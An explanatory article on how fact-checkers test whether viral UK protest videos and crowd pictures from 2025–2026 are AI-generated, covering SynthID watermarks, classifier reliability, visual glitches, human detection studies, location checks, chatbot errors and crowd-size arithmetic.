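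The event was real. Agency photographs from the press call in Edinburgh show a very similar scene, with readable signs and a darker billboard. The party said it had edited its picture quickly to enhance the billboard, obscured by bright sunlight, and that the people were "100% real". It did not tell Full Fact whether it had used AI, and the article does not give a SynthID result. But if someone had used Google's AI to brighten the billboard, a detector could have correctly found a watermark in a picture of a real gathering.

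This case also weakens the evidence from visual glitches. People look for garbled signs and merging bodies to identify a wholly generated picture, but here they appeared in an enhanced photograph. An image with both a watermark and visual glitches can therefore still show a real crowd. Hutchinson did not list the march reel's tell-tale signs, so readers cannot tell whether an edit could have produced them.

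Other edits change what a picture means. Before the Makerfield by-election in June 2026, people shared two versions of a photograph of Reform UK campaigners. In one, a man held a sign that mentioned the sex offender Jimmy Savile. In the other, he held a banner with the Reform candidate's face. The Reform MP Lee Anderson shared the second as "the original picture". In Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026), the digital forensics expert Siwei Lyu concluded that an AI tool had replaced the Savile sign with the banner. Lyu also found damage to nearby signs, which the tool had failed to keep consistent. Anderson deleted the post, and a councillor in the photograph apologised for appearing beside the Savile sign.

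Anyone who dismissed the edited picture as "AI" would have missed that the meeting took place. Likewise, the White House picture showed a real arrest, though the tears were false. People also make such edits against Reform. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes an account that took genuine photographs of Anderson with supporters and altered the supporters' ethnicity.

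Fact-checkers can use other evidence alongside a watermark, as Full Fact did with a video of a supposed cost-of-living protest that appeared online in May. The clip opens with an aerial view of crowded streets, then cuts to a man in the crowd who complains about bills and immigration. Full Fact found SynthID in both the pictures and the sound. In slow motion, the flags behind the man morph into one another. The aerial shot resembles central London, but the streets do not match any place in the capital.

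The geography is the best evidence that a model generated this aerial shot, because an edit that only added marchers to a real recording would normally leave the streets in place. Full Fact also found no matching footage or credible news reports. It rated the claim "altered" under Meta's fact-checking programme, explaining that AI had created the footage. Someone who saw only the rating could be misled, because "altered" suggests there was an original recording.

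### Why marks in both tracks count for more

A video of a real event can easily end up with a watermark in only one track. Google's example of a result with a mark only in the sound would fit a genuine recording with an AI-generated voice or added music. The AI audio may also have been added for honest reasons. PPC Land notes that Google's live translation tool marks the speech it synthesises, so a video of a real rally speech could carry SynthID in its sound because someone had translated it for viewers abroad.

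A watermark found only in the pictures, and not in the sound, could mean that someone used AI to brighten a dark video and kept the original sound. It could also mean that someone added a recording of a real crowd to a fully AI-generated silent clip. The watermark alone does little to show which happened.

Watermarks in both tracks are harder to explain by a partial edit, because someone would have had to use AI on both the pictures and the sound of a genuine recording. A model that generates video with sound could produce both marks in one step. If, for illustration, 90% of wholly generated clips with SynthID had it in both tracks, but only 10% of AI-edited recordings with SynthID did, finding both marks would make the odds of a wholly generated clip, rather than an edited recording, nine times higher. No one has published the real percentages, and they will change if popular editing apps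 start to process pictures and sound together.

Besides protecting against detector errors, the second mark makes it less likely that the video is an edited recording, a possibility that even a perfect detector would leave open. An edited recording is still possible, so a fact-checker would also want to know whether the streets exist and whether anyone else filmed the crowd.

### When the difference does not matter

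Some claims can be checked without knowing whether AI made a picture or only edited it. Full Fact wrote that Google's AI tools had "either made or edited" the crowd picture that people wrongly linked to the Unite the Kingdom march. It did not need to establish which, because the picture was older than the march.

Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, investigated the same picture for Lead Stories. A post on X had used it as evidence that a police figure of 50,000 marchers was far too low, citing an estimate by the chatbot Grok that the picture alone showed 200,000 to 400,000 people. Malashenko found that the picture had already gone viral on 27 February and 23 April. Search results also pointed to a March 2025 Facebook post in a group promoting two Liberian comedians, but the picture was no longer available there.

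Gemini found a SynthID watermark in the picture. Malashenko also tried two AI classifiers, one of which rated the picture 68% fake and the other 99% likely to be AI-generated. Those scores are weaker evidence than the watermark, and the gap between them is a reason not to take either percentage literally.

Grok's estimate would not help even if the picture turned out to be a real photograph of a different crowd with a light AI edit, because counting the people in a picture cannot show where or when they gathered.

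The march reel is harder to debunk because its caption gives no date or place. An older copy would not refute a claim that a huge march once took place somewhere in the UK, so the case against the reel relies much more on showing that a model generated it.

### What a generated clip can still record

A recording is evidence of a crowd's size because what the camera captures depends on how many people are there. But a model could generate the same packed street whether a million people had marched that day or nobody had. The reel therefore doesn't support the claim that there was a huge march, even if its maker believed there had been one.

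A detected watermark does not prove that no such march took place. Someone can generate a video of a real event, perhaps because they have no footage of it. The claim "This march did not happen as shown" is justified in the sense that nobody filmed this crowd in this street. To show that no march of similar size occurred, a fact-checker would need evidence about actual marches.

People do make this mistake, and sometimes go further. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, described a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. Hive, an AI classifier, rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Some social media users took this as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Other images of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Hive's result didn't come from a watermark, but a correct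 SynthID result for the same light edit would not have supported the rumour any better.

An animated photograph is the hardest case for this argument. For the Gemini test, Schenk had the chatbot turn an AI-generated picture of a robot into a short video, but someone could start from a genuine photograph of a packed street instead. The marks would correctly identify the resulting video as AI-generated, yet the number of people in its opening frame could come from a real march.

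Finding a source photograph would settle the matter, as it did for the fake picture of Shabana Mahmood in a keffiyeh. Full Fact could point to an original in which the home secretary wore neither the headscarf nor the green coat. Hutchinson mentions no source photograph in the verdict on the march reel. The watermark shows that a model generated the video, but it leaves a small possibility that the crowd was real.

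### Whose tool left the mark

When only Google used SynthID, a mark pointed to Google's tools. Full Fact's wording for the Unite the Kingdom picture reflects this and holds up well. The picture was circulating three months before OpenAI announced it would adopt SynthID. Malashenko's check was on 18 May, the day before that announcement, and used Gemini, which recognises only the marks of Google's own tools.

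For the cost-of-living video, Full Fact described SynthID as a watermark on content from "Google or OpenAI tools". That is a fair description of the watermark but rather loose for this clip, whose marked video and sound most likely came from Google's tools. The clip was online on 21 May, when OpenAI had announced SynthID only for pictures.

Full Fact's wording on the Mahmood picture is more specific about the company but less consistent about what its tool did. In the article's summary, Full Fact wrote that SynthID shows the picture "was generated with OpenAI tools", but its verdict is that someone edited the picture with AI. Both can be true because an image tool can produce a new picture from an old one. "Edited" is the better word because readers then know the fake was made from a real photograph. Full Fact learned this from the original photograph, not the watermark.

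A fact-checker can identify the company more reliably by using a detector that recognises only that company's marks. In November 2026, Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own detector had flagged an image of a badly damaged skyscraper as made with OpenAI's tools. As separate evidence about the event, it noted that the image did not match official pictures of recent attacks.

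Hutchinson did not name the detector in her verdict on the march reel. If she had, readers would have a much better idea of whose tool made the reel.

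## How a fake is identified without a watermark

If the detector had found no watermark in the march reel, Hutchinson could not have concluded from that that the march was real. SynthID's detector finds only SynthID, and many generators do not add it. According to the EBU, Meta marks its AI content with its own watermark, Content Seal, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses other invisible watermarks for its tools. Anyone can also download an open-weight video model, whose developers publish the trained network, and run it at home without adding a watermark.

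Watermarks can also get lost, and some people remove them deliberately. Heavy compression or strong filters can weaken SynthID until the detector misses it. The EBU cites a Reuters test in July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI pictures after cropping.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a clip is real when more fakes carry a mark that the detector can find. Suppose half of 1,000 suspicious clips are AI-generated, and the detector finds SynthID in 40% of those. It flags 200 fakes, misses 300, and leaves practically all of the 500 real clips unflagged. About 300 of the 800 unflagged clips are then fakes, so a negative result only reduces the chance of a fake from 50% to about 38%. If the detector could find a mark in 90% of fakes, the chance would fall to about 9%. Nobody has published the actual share of fakes with a detectable mark, and it presumably varies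 a lot between platforms.

### The Threads video of May 2026

The closest comparison with the September reel is a video that the account torontopost11 posted on Threads on 21 May 2026. The caption described a "Massive Rally" for Palestine filling the streets of London. The post had more than 20,000 views and 390 reshares by the time Thai PBS Verify, the fact-checking team of Thailand's public broadcaster, examined it. The team's article *AI-generated video claims to depict “massive UK protest for Palestine”* concludes that the footage is entirely AI-generated, citing an AI classifier's score of 99.9%, an error in a flag, and news reports.

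The flag is good evidence, though less decisive than Thai PBS Verify thought. A Palestinian flag has black, white and green stripes with the black at the top, and the black stripe in the video was in the wrong place. Thai PBS Verify's wording could mean that it was in the middle or at the bottom. No ordinary Palestinian flag has a black stripe in the middle, but if the stripe was at the bottom, a real marcher might have been holding the flag upside down.

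The news reports are the weakest of the three. They show that tens of thousands of people marched for Palestine in London on 16 May, five days before the post, which if anything makes the caption more plausible. Thai PBS Verify added that the real demonstrations looked nothing like the video, which is more useful, but it did not compare the streets in the video with the march's route from South Kensington to Waterloo Place. That comparison would have been a good test, because the route was public and its streets are well photographed.

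### What a 99.9% score means

The score came from Hive, the same classifier that rated a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. A classifier is a neural network trained on clips labelled as real or AI-generated. For each new clip, it outputs a number scaled to between 0 and 100%. This number is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, so that, for example, about 999 of every 1,000 clips scored 99.9% are AI-generated.

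A classifier can be calibrated for one collection of clips and not for another. As with a watermark detector, the chance that a flagged clip is fake depends on how many of the checked clips are fakes. Suppose, generously, that Hive's scores are perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the clips are AI-generated. A score of 99.9% then multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 999. If only 20% of the checked clips are fakes, a clip with that score still has about a 99.6% chance of being fake, so the share of fakes is not the main problem with the score for the Threads video.

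The bigger problem is that Thai PBS Verify gave no evidence that Hive is calibrated for compressed crowd videos. Suppose half of AI-generated clips score 99.9% or more, but so do 1% of genuine ones. Such a score then multiplies the odds that a clip is AI-generated by 50, not 999. If the chance was 20% before the score, it rises to about 93%. This would still be strong evidence, but about 7% of such verdicts would be wrong, instead of 0.4%.

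Other classifiers make confident mistakes. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven that are built on models trained on both pictures and language. Most of the seven labelled most videos real, yet some real videos were among those they most confidently labelled fake. The paper did not test Hive.

### Classifiers, new generators and reposting

Liu and colleagues tested 18 classifiers on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited. The fakes came from recent models such as Wan 2.2 and LTX-2. To imitate reposting, the researchers compressed each video one to 20 times, using settings measured from Instagram, TikTok, X and three other services.

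When the classifiers were set to wrongly flag 1% of real clips, the best one, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes. If 20% of the checked clips were fakes, about 78% of the clips it flagged would be fakes. The equivalent figure for SynthID, based on its published tests on still pictures, was 99.6%.

WaveRep looks for faint traces that generators accidentally leave in a picture's fine detail, but compression discards fine detail. Before any reposting, WaveRep gave a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video 93% of the time, a measure called the AUC. After five rounds of compression, the AUC was close to 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. SynthID has an advantage here because its developers trained the mark to survive compression.

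Another classifier, D3, classifies videos by how the picture changes from frame to frame. Reposting barely affected its performance, but its AUC was only about 69% even beforehand, and at its normal setting it wrongly flagged 44% of the real videos. Its false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with common camera faults, such as autofocus that keeps hunting or grain in low light, than on other real videos. A phone video of a genuine march at dusk could easily have both faults.

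New generators make fakes harder to detect even without compression. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to make new videos from the first frame of each. The seven conventional classifiers in the study had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests. On the new videos, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator.

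The team also tested two models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect AI video, in five configurations. On average, these caught 46.0% of the fakes in a smaller set of clips. After the team compressed the clips, halved their resolution, cut the frame rate and added a made-up news badge, the models caught 1.4%. In a separate comparison on compressed clips, adding only the badge cut the share of fakes caught from 29.9% to 14.0%.

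Commercial products may do better. In the summer of 2026 NVIDIA introduced a classifier for newsrooms that it describes as resilient to compression, but the EBU had mixed results with the demo. For now, a high score justifies examining a clip more closely but is not enough on its own to publish a verdict.

### Errors in the picture and the sound

A video model generates frames that look plausible in sequence, but it does not track each person in the crowd. Someone who passes behind a flag may reappear as a different person or not reappear at all. In *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media*, Lincoln (2026) found protesters who suddenly appeared and others who merged into the people next to them. In *AI-generated video of people marching in London shared online*, Asl (2026) spotted a police officer merging into a marcher at the front of the crowd. Both Full Fact journalists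 also found SynthID watermarks, so these errors were not the only evidence that the videos were fake.

On 27 November 2026, Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) covered a video of a large crowd marching slowly down a street with Union Jacks, St George's Cross flags and cardboard signs. Its summary cites visual glitches typical of AI. Three days later, Lincoln (2026), in *Video of England flags hanging from flats*, examined a clip that supposedly showed people hanging flags from their balconies after a housing agency told a pensioner to take his down. Lincoln based the verdict on visual inconsistencies and sound glitches.

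Some visual errors are stronger evidence of a fake than others. Distorted signs are weaker evidence because compression can make a placard's lettering look like nonsense, and the SNP's enhanced photograph had distorted signs although the gathering was real. A marcher vanishing in the middle of an open street is much harder to explain in genuine footage. Flags that morph into each other when a fact-checker slows the footage down, as in the cost-of-living video, are also hard to explain as a camera fault.

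Checking an error often requires knowing what the real thing looks like. Thai PBS Verify needed a reference picture of the Palestinian flag. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, examined a video of a police officer beside a queue of airline passengers and found that the police vests did not match those in verified photographs of the Australian Federal Police. People in the queue also morphed, and a sheet of paper moved unnaturally when the officer pulled it off a clipboard.

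### How well people recognise AI video

These errors help only if people notice them. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people who didn't work with AI, computer graphics or video. The viewers spotted 79% of the fakes that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from typed text. The study used only six clips per method, and because each method had its own generator, it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

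Xue, Qian and colleagues ran a much larger test in November 2025 (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Each of 973 US adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and on average they correctly identified 62.5% as real or AI-generated. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 45% right but were 62% sure of their answers on average, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% sure.

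| Study | Viewers | AI clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 adults | 57% | 64% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 US adults | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 reviewers | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists | 44.5% | 66.9% |

Liu and colleagues tested viewers on 22 difficult clips, 12 of them AI-generated or AI-edited. The viewers got 54.7% right, almost the same as the 54.5% they would have got by calling every clip AI. The specialists did slightly worse than the students, though 13 people are too few to prove much.

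People also mistake genuine footage for fakes. In the test by Liang and colleagues, participants judged real crisis clips to be AI-generated 22.8% of the time. Many commenters being sure that a march video "looks like AI" is therefore weak evidence that it is fake, even when they are right.

None of these studies tested people specifically on videos of marches. A crowd has hundreds of faces and flags that a model can get wrong, but each is small and on screen briefly. Sarfraz et al. and Xue et al. also removed the sound, which can contain errors too, as it did in the video of the England flags.

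### Whether visible errors are becoming rarer

AI-generated videos are probably getting harder for people to spot. In *FakeParts* (2025), a study that mostly used older generators, 80 people each judged 20 clips and got 75.3% right, which was better than any of the automated methods. Clips from Google's Veo 2 were already harder for them to judge because the motion was more coherent. People got around 60% right in newer studies, but those used different clips and participants, so the drop is only a rough measure of how much the generators have improved.

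The test by Liang and colleagues gives a fairer comparison between generators, because the same reviewers judged videos that started from the same frames. They recognised 75.8% of the clips from the open-weight model OmniWeaving as fake, but only 45.1% from the commercial model Kling and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0, which is also commercial. For 633 of the generated clips, all five reviewers who judged the clip thought it was real.

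Full Fact still found glitches in fake marches in September and November 2026, but its published cases are a biased sample because fact-checkers can expose only the fakes that contain a detectable flaw or mark. Fact-checkers also slow footage down and search it for mistakes, which few people do while scrolling on a phone. Full Fact's *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* warns that there are few guaranteed signs and that fakes may become harder to spot. Finding no errors is already poor evidence that a clip is real, although a clear error is still good evidence that it is fake.

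### Other footage and the location

Fact-checkers can look for evidence outside the clip, because what happened in the street stays the same however good AI generators become. They often start with a reverse image search, using a still from the video to find matching pictures. This works very well for miscaptioned footage, because an older copy turns up. An AI-generated clip usually has no older original, but the search can still help. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* describes a search in which Google's results flagged a picture of a supposed event in Birmingham as "Made with Google AI".

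Footage from a second angle would be strong evidence that a march was real. If 100,000 people marched and only one in 1,000 posted a video, there would be 100 clips of the same streets in the same weather. The lack of any such clip is strong evidence against a claim of a huge march, but much weaker evidence against a claim of a small one.

Fact-checkers can use this test even when a real protest took place. In October 2025, an X post with more than 154,000 views showed protesters forming an illuminated human banner, supposedly at a British "No Kings" protest against President Trump. People in England joined those protests, but in *Video that supposedly shows ‘No Kings’ protest in the United Kingdom*, Briceño (2025) of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact found no similar footage from the UK. The clip also carried a watermark from Veo, so Briceño did not have to rely on the search alone.

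The location can be even more revealing. Full Fact examined a picture that seemed to show a protest on the Mall, the avenue from Buckingham Palace to Admiralty Arch, but the arch in the picture looked like the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. Full Fact also found no evidence that the protest had entered the Mall. Even with clues like these, Full Fact often says only that content is "likely" or "almost certainly" AI-generated.

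A correct location is much weaker evidence that a video is real than a wrong location is that it is fake. Liang and colleagues gave their generators a frame of real footage to start from, and anyone can do the same with a photograph of Whitehall. The buildings would then be right, but the marchers could still be invented.

The September reel includes a shot from a tall building, which should suit this method because a high view shows rooftops and the street layout. Hutchinson does not mention the location in the verdict. If someone showed that the streets do not exist, the case against the reel would no longer depend so heavily on Google's detector.

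### Missing news coverage

News organisations often miss small demonstrations, but they would be very unlikely to miss one that filled the centre of a British city. Full Fact used this argument against the cost-of-living video.

The test works best when a caption gives a date and a place, but many of these videos give neither. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a common pattern in fake UK protest videos, where huge crowds appear with only a vague explanation of what they are protesting about. The caption on the September reel fits that pattern. Without a date and place, a fact-checker can't look up the reports for a particular day and has to argue instead that a crowd of that size anywhere in the country would have made the news.

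Some fake videos include an explanation for the lack of news coverage. In the flag march video from November, a man says, "The mainstream media refuses to show you this." To viewers who believe him, the lack of news reports seems to support the video. A search for other people's phone footage is most useful in such cases, because no editor could have stopped thousands of marchers from posting their own.

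### Chatbots as fact-checkers

In February 2026 Full Fact began testing whether chatbots could check claims, using ones it was about to publish articles on. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Full Fact asked again after the article came out.

It identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, and each entry can cover up to four models. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate or rank the chatbots from this count.

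Several of the errors involved crowds:

- Grok accepted the AI-generated cost-of-living video as real, and still did so after Full Fact had published its check.
- Grok also accepted an AI-generated picture of an "anti-Reform" rally in Wigan. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the same picture as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale".
- Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton.
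- ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook a video of the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom march for the one in May 2026.

The chatbots also made the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated the claim after Full Fact published its article.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method, and X did not respond. Full Fact had used the companies' developer interfaces, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. This is a fair criticism of the trial as a test of image recognition, since a chatbot may not have been able to open the links, but a chatbot that cannot access a picture should not call it real.

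Google said that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it repeated the test. Newer models may well be better, but Full Fact's articles were already online when Google ran its test, and chatbots in the trial had often corrected themselves by citing those articles. Google's test therefore can't show how its website would have answered on the day a fake appeared.

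Liang and colleagues avoided the problem with links by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the videos themselves. Its accuracy was 54.7% on the 633 fakes that had fooled all five reviewers, paired with the real clips they were based on. A chatbot that agrees with a published fact-check may also just be repeating it, so its answer shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

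## The fake crowd, genuine marches and similar fakes

A viewer of a video like the September reel might conclude that a march took place, that the video is footage of it, and that the crowd was as big as it looks. Full Fact showed that the video isn't real footage. A march could still have taken place, and the crowd could have been that big, but the reel isn't evidence of either.

Three weeks earlier, on 6 September 2026, hundreds of people had gathered in Portsmouth for a real anti-migrant protest. Full Fact's *Fake images of Portsmouth small boats protest circulate online* (2026) found that two pictures shared as showing the protesters were AI-generated.

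The protest in the Birmingham clip of April 2026 seems to have been invented. According to its caption, more than 500 people had gathered to protest against the government, but Full Fact found no credible reports of such a protest, and West Midlands Police were not aware of one. The square in the clip also did not match the real layout of Centenary Square, beside the Library of Birmingham, and buses and cars travelled backwards.

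A post can also exaggerate the size of a crowd in real footage. If someone films a genuine march of 5,000 people and captions it "half a million", a watermark detector won't reveal the error, so a fact-checker needs a count.

### Pro-Palestine protests in September 2026

The reel's caption doesn't name an event, but a viewer might have connected it with real protests. On Saturday 26 September, three days before Full Fact published its check, pro-Palestine demonstrators gathered in Liverpool, where the governing Labour Party was about to hold its annual conference. The Palestinian news agency Safa described a mass demonstration with Palestinian flags and slogans aimed at the British government in *فلسطين حاضرة بقوة بواجهة مؤتمر "حزب العمال" البريطاني وسط ضغوطات على الحكومة* (2026). The word "mass" could describe a crowd of two thousand or fifty thousand.

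Protesters gathered in Liverpool the next day to oppose the government's ban on the group Palestine Action. Williamson (2026), in *Hundreds Defy Palestine Action Ban at Burnham’s First Labour Conference*, put the turnout at almost 200. *Dutzende Festnahmen bei Demo für Palestine Action in England* (2026), from the German regional newspaper Pforzheimer-Zeitung, put it at more than 250. The protesters stood outside the conference with signs rather than marching, and there were too few of them to be mistaken for the enormous crowd in the reel. Even for a crowd this small, the second figure is at least a quarter higher than the first, though people may have arrived between the two counts.

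The largest pro-Palestine marches usually take place in London, and their main organiser is the Palestine Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met announces conditions for Palestine Coalition protest* (2026), published on 9 October, the coalition's member groups had organised 35 large protests since October 2023, or nearly one a month. The Metropolitan Police's *Conditions for National March for Palestine on Saturday, 18 July* gives the route for one of them, from Russell Square to Whitehall. The next national march the police announced after the reel was on 10 October.

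These marches are so frequent that a fake video of a "recent" one hardly needs a date. Most UK viewers will remember news of a real march not long before, so they will easily believe that one took place. They will often be right, but that doesn't show that the footage is real.

### Disputed attendance figures

The attendance at real marches is often disputed too. London had two large marches on 16 May 2026, and organisers of the pro-Palestine march claimed at least 250,000 people. The police had forecast 30,000 and later estimated 15,000 to 20,000, so the organisers' figure was 12 to 17 times the police estimate.

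People on both sides of politics exaggerate crowd sizes. The exaggeration was greater for the Unite the Kingdom march on the same day, which some supporters claimed drew millions. The police estimated about 60,000. Two million would be 33 times the police figure.

The figures for 10 October 2026 are just as far apart. The Metropolitan Police expected between 7,000 and 10,000 people at that day's events, a total that appears to include a counter-protest by the group Stop The Hate. In the Irish Examiner, Reynolds and Crabbe (2026), in *Several arrests made as thousands descend on London for pro-Palestine protest*, wrote of "thousands". Other outlets gave much higher figures:

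- Anadolu's *Londra'da yüz binlerce kişi Filistin'e destek için yürüdü*, from the Turkish state news agency, reported hundreds of thousands.
- Middle East Monitor's *An estimated quarter of a million join London march marking three years* (2026) put the estimate in its headline.
- Keenan (2026), in *More Than 250,000 March in London in Solidarity With Palestinians*, reported a similar figure for the Palestine News Network.
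- Workers Revolutionary Party's *Victory to Palestine!* (2026) claimed more than 300,000.

Some of these four figures may share a source, because organisers often announce a figure from the stage and sympathetic outlets may simply repeat it. The police figure was a forecast from the day before, and the real turnout may have been well above it. "Thousands" could describe almost any large crowd, although an editor who believed that a quarter of a million people were there would probably have chosen a bigger word.

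Some of the disagreement may be about what to count. The police may want to know how many people are on the street at the busiest moment, because that determines how many officers they need. Organisers want to include everyone who came at any point in the day. If half the crowd goes home early and newcomers take their places, the total is 50% higher than the peak, and both sides can be right. But this can't explain the gap on 16 May. To get from a peak of 20,000 to a total of 250,000, the crowd would have had to replace itself completely more than 11 times in an afternoon.

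### Estimating a crowd from its area

The usual way to check a claim about a standing crowd is to multiply the area it covers by its density:

> number of people = length × width × people per square metre

A crowd filling 500 metres of a street 20 metres wide would cover 10,000 square metres. At two people per square metre, which is fairly tight, that would be 20,000 people, the top of the police estimate for the pro-Palestine march on 16 May. At the same density, 250,000 people would fill 6.25 km of the street.

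The length and width are easy to measure on a map once someone has identified the street. Density is much harder to estimate and causes most of the honest disagreement. The same 500 metres would hold 10,000 people at one per square metre and 40,000 at four, which is a crush. A careful analyst divides the picture into sections and estimates each one separately, because a crowd is usually packed near the stage or the front banner and thinner elsewhere. But 250,000 people could not fit into those 500 metres, because they would have to stand 25 to a square metre.

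Camera position also affects how dense a crowd looks. From street level, the people in front hide the gaps behind them, so a thin crowd can look solid. Analysts prefer a view from above because it shows the gaps. The September reel shows no real street, but its view from a tall building makes it look like the best kind of evidence for judging a crowd's size.

The method can be applied to the claims about 10 October. Anadolu reported that the march was about 4 km long. If the whole route had been 20 metres wide, it would have covered 80,000 square metres, so 250,000 people would have filled all of it at just over three per square metre, and 300,000 at 3.75. People can stand that close together but can't comfortably walk. Marchers also couldn't use the full width of the street in places, since the Metropolitan Police barred them from an emergency access lane on Westminster Bridge.

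This is a good reason to doubt that 250,000 people were on the route at the same moment. It doesn't rule out the claim, because they didn't all have to be there at once.

### Counting a march that moves

A photograph of a march shows only the people in view at that moment. Some have already passed, others have yet to set off, and a few have stepped away. Multiplying area by density therefore gives the number of people in the picture, not the number who marched. Adding up the counts from several photographs can make the result worse, because the same people may appear in more than one as they move along the route.

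A better method is to stand at one point and count the people who pass over time. Counting every head is impractical for a large march, but an observer can count for one minute in every ten and fill in the rest. It is also possible to make a rough estimate from the march's speed:

> people who pass = width × people per square metre × speed × time

If marchers fill a 20-metre-wide street at one person per square metre, which leaves room to walk, and move at half a metre per second, ten people pass a given point every second, or 36,000 an hour. The table below applies this flow, and the standing density of two people per square metre, to the figures for the London marches.

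| Figure | Where it comes from | Length of 20 m street, standing | Time to pass one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Top of the police forecast, 10 October | 250 m | 17 minutes |
| 20,000 | Top of the police estimate, pro-Palestine march, 16 May | 500 m | 33 minutes |
| 60,000 | Police estimate, Unite the Kingdom march, 16 May | 1.5 km | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 250,000 | Organisers' minimum, pro-Palestine march, 16 May | 6.25 km | About 7 hours |
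| 300,000 | Workers Revolutionary Party's minimum, 10 October | 7.5 km | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 2,000,000 | The least that "millions" can mean, Unite the Kingdom march, 16 May | 50 km | More than two days |

On 10 October the march was due to assemble at noon, and the rally in Whitehall had to end by 18:30. At this rate, a crowd of a quarter of a million would not have finished crossing Westminster Bridge by then.

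The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the marchers were twice as dense and kept up the same speed, 250,000 could pass in about three and a half hours, but denser crowds tend to walk more slowly, so it would probably take longer. Photographs of full streets can't settle such a dispute, but an unbroken recording from a fixed point on Waterloo Bridge very nearly could. If it showed the last marchers passing twenty minutes after the first, there were not 250,000 of them.

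A count at one point still misses anyone who joins further along or leaves before reaching it. Comparing that count with a second one near the end of the route shows how much the crowd changed on the way.

Full Fact couldn't have used this arithmetic to determine whether the September reel was real, because it only tests a claimed crowd size and the caption doesn't give one. But by the same arithmetic, a video that seems to show several kilometres of packed streets implies a far bigger crowd than police estimated for either march on 16 May.

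### Fakes for other causes

Fakes like the September reel were already common in 2025, and people have made them for many causes. Tariq (2025), in *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, described AI-generated clips of Israelis apologising to Iran, of a protest in Ukraine and of an anti-Trump crowd in Los Angeles. The cases below are the closest to the reel in subject, place or date.

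| Fake | Real protest behind it? | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Palestine rally in Japan, 2025 | Protests in Japan, but not the one in the video | No figure |
| Unite the Kingdom picture, September 2025 | Yes, in London on the same day | 130,000 reactions to one Facebook post |
| "No Kings" protest in the UK, October 2025 | Yes, in England on the same day | More than 154,000 views on X |
| Anti-government protest in Birmingham, April 2026 | None that police knew of | More than 6,800 likes |
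| "Unity" march in London, September 2026 | None named | No figure |
| Protest in Manchester, September 2026 | None named | No figure |

The Unite the Kingdom picture must have reached many more people than the "No Kings" clip, although their figures in the table look similar. The table counts reactions for the picture and views for the clip. An account can watch a video several times but normally leaves only one reaction on a post, and most people who see a post don't react. The picture was captioned "Wat a turnout", and Full Fact reported that Elon Musk, who had addressed the rally by video link, reposted it on X.

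The Japanese case is the closest in subject. The post claimed to show the largest demonstration for Palestine in Japan's history, "after Sydney, Australia". Full Fact's *Video shared with claims it shows a large 'pro-Palestine' demo in Japan* reports that digital forensics specialist Hany Farid's team extracted SynthID from both the pictures and the sound, as Full Fact later did with the September reel. A second expert found that a stadium-like building in the video did not match any known protest site in Japan.

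Full Fact also noted that crowds at large events without tickets are hard to estimate, and it saw no evidence that the Sydney protests were the largest of their kind in the world. Ranking a march as the "largest" or "second largest" also requires reliable counts for all the other marches, and these rarely exist.

The illuminated human banner in the "No Kings" clip had a real counterpart, but the real one was on a San Francisco beach in daylight. Briceño found that some of the chanting was gibberish and some protesters were missing hands or feet.

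The fakes closest in date to the pro-Palestine reel are the London and Manchester clips from late September 2026. Full Fact published its checks of those clips on 23 and 25 September respectively, and its check of the pro-Palestine reel on 29 September. All three were Facebook reels that showed a very large crowd and had a SynthID watermark. The London and Manchester crowds had England flags, and some of the London marchers also carried Union Jacks. The pro-Palestine reel had different flags but much the same format, as did the Threads video of a "Massive Rally" for Palestine in May.

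### What the fakes have in common

The videos nearly always focus on the size of the crowd. Asl quoted the phrase "massive crowd" from the London caption, and Lincoln found it in the Manchester one too. In the England flag video that Full Fact checked in November, a man tells viewers, "Just look at the size of this crowd." The London caption gives no cause for the march beyond "a powerful display of unity".

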